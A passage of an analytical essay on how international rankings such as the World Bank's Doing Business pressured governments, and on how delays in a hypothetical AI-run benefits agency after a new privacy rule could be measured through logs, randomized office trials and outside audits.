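Kelley and Simmons, in *Introduction to Special Issue of International Organization*, argue that international rankings influence governments mostly by comparing them repeatedly, which makes ministers worry about their own reputation and their country's. The best-studied example is Doing Business, in which the World Bank ranked countries from 2006 by how quick and cheap their rules made it to run a firm. Bank staff explained the appeal in one paper, writing that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

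Many governments did respond. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that more than 50 states had set up reform committees that used the index. Between 2007 and 2014, these states made an average of 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other states. They rose about one place per reform, nearly twice as much as other states, which suggests that they chose reforms partly for their effect on the ranking. But governments that were already keen on reform may have been more likely to set up a committee.

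The effect of publishing the ranking is harder to isolate because the Bank had already released much of the data. Doshi and colleagues looked at four measures of how hard it was to start a business. After allowing for the existing trend, they found a break in two of them in 2006, and the effects were small.

They also ran an experiment in which 150 American investment professionals read the same economic facts about an unnamed country. On a seven-point scale, those told that it ranked 30th were about 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing there than those told that it ranked 130th, but not significantly more willing than those who saw no ranking. A bad rank therefore seems to hurt a country more than a good one helps it, at least when investors have little other information.

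The index mostly measured written laws, which an earlier study had found largely unrelated to what firms experienced. In some badly ranked countries, companies got construction permits faster than in better-ranked ones. The Bank's choice of measures was also political. The index rewarded lower costs for business, and the Bank removed the labour components after unions and the International Labour Organization complained. A future ranking of AI-run services could similarly reward speed and ignore privacy, which would pressure governments to weaken privacy rules.

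The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported that staff had altered China's figures under pressure from the Bank's leadership, so that China ranked 78th instead of 85th. The Bank's former chief executive disputed the findings about her role. If the investigators were right, a ranking meant to influence governments was altered out of concern for one government's reputation. A bond price is much harder to falsify in this way, because investors who think it is too high can sell.

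### Why AI performance is harder to read than a bond price

AI-run systems may meet fewer of the conditions that make market pressure visible to outsiders. The entries in the right-hand column below are mostly expectations, since few such systems exist yet.

| | Government bond | AI-run system |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | One yield for each bond | Speed, cost, errors, complaints and others |
| Who produces the figure | Many buyers and sellers | Often the agency or the provider |
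| How soon it moves | Minutes | Days to years |
| Comparison | Other countries' bonds | Perhaps none, if the country has one national system |
| Evidence about causes | Trading records, mostly confidential | Logs of each decision, and possibly trials |

The more measures an agency publishes, the easier it is to find one that has got worse. Suppose it publishes 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of getting noticeably worse by chance in any month. The probability that at least one gets worse is 64%. So after most new policies, an opponent could point to a measure that had got worse, while the government could point to others that had not. Measures can also move in opposite directions. For example, a system might process claims faster because it has started rejecting difficult ones, some of them wrongly.

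The company that runs the system may also be the only one able to check the figures. Irwin and colleagues note that users see only a model's output, while its provider sees the whole process, so a provider can overstate how many tokens it used and overcharge. A provider that dislikes a new regulation could likewise blame the rule for a slowdown that its own cost-cutting caused.

### A benefits agency and a privacy rule

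A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a month. Its AI system checks each claim against tax and bank records, pays the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to staff. Payment takes four days on average. On 1 March a new privacy rule requires the agency to ask claimants' permission before it reads their bank records. Some claimants reply late, so more claims go to staff, and the agency can complete only 90,000 a month.

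On the day the rule takes effect, almost nothing happens. The backlog then grows by 10,000 claims a month. After three months, 30,000 claims are waiting, and a new claimant has to wait for the agency to clear them first:

$$\frac{30{,}000}{90{,}000} = \frac{1}{3}\ \text{of a month} \approx 10\ \text{days}$$

After six months the extra wait is about 20 days. If the agency publishes quarterly averages, the January to March figure rises only from 4 days to about 4.6, because two of those months were normal. By the time the delay becomes a scandal, the provider may have updated its software and unemployment may have risen, so each side can blame something else.

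Claimants who can't pay their rent complain to members of parliament, and the minister considers weakening the rule. This would be a structural constraint as long as nobody had made a threat. But unlike higher yields, late payments don't cost the treasury money. They leave it holding cash for longer, so the pressure has to come from claimants, who often have little political influence.

The minister may also have a cheap alternative. If one caseworker can handle 200 claims a month, hiring 50 more would stop the backlog from growing and let the minister keep the privacy rule. At €60,000 each, they would cost €3 million a year. Like a lender of last resort, they would keep payments going when the usual system could not.

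That only works if people still know how to do the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does. An agency that dismissed its caseworkers years ago might need many months to train new ones, and weakening the privacy rule would then look much more attractive.

### What logs and trials could reveal

The agency's records could nevertheless make the delay easier to explain than a bond sell-off. Suppose the system logs the time of every step, and the logs show that claims needing neither bank records nor staff still take four days. Those claims went through the same updated software, so the update probably did not cause the delay. Outsiders lacked such a comparison in several of the bond crises.

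A trial would be better evidence. The agency could introduce the rule in 50 of its 100 offices, chosen at random, and compare waiting times after three months. If office averages normally vary with a standard deviation of 3 days, the margin of error would be about 1.2 days either way, easily small enough to detect a ten-day delay. A rise in unemployment would affect both groups about equally, so it would not distort the result. The British government could not have tested its 2022 mini-budget this way, because it could not have applied it to only half the country.

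Parliament may object to such a trial because it wants a privacy right to apply to everyone from the same day. The offices would also need separate staff, because a shared team busy with permission requests would slow claims in both groups and hide part of the effect.

The public might never see the results either, because the agency and its provider would hold the logs, much as the Banque de France and the president's advisers held the best information about French reserves in 1983. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could independently check AI providers' token counts. An outside auditor could similarly check waiting times.

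Even a published trial could not show whether the delay changed the minister's mind, because a minister who had always disliked the rule could use the result as a pretext for repealing it. Event studies of bond yields have the same limitation.
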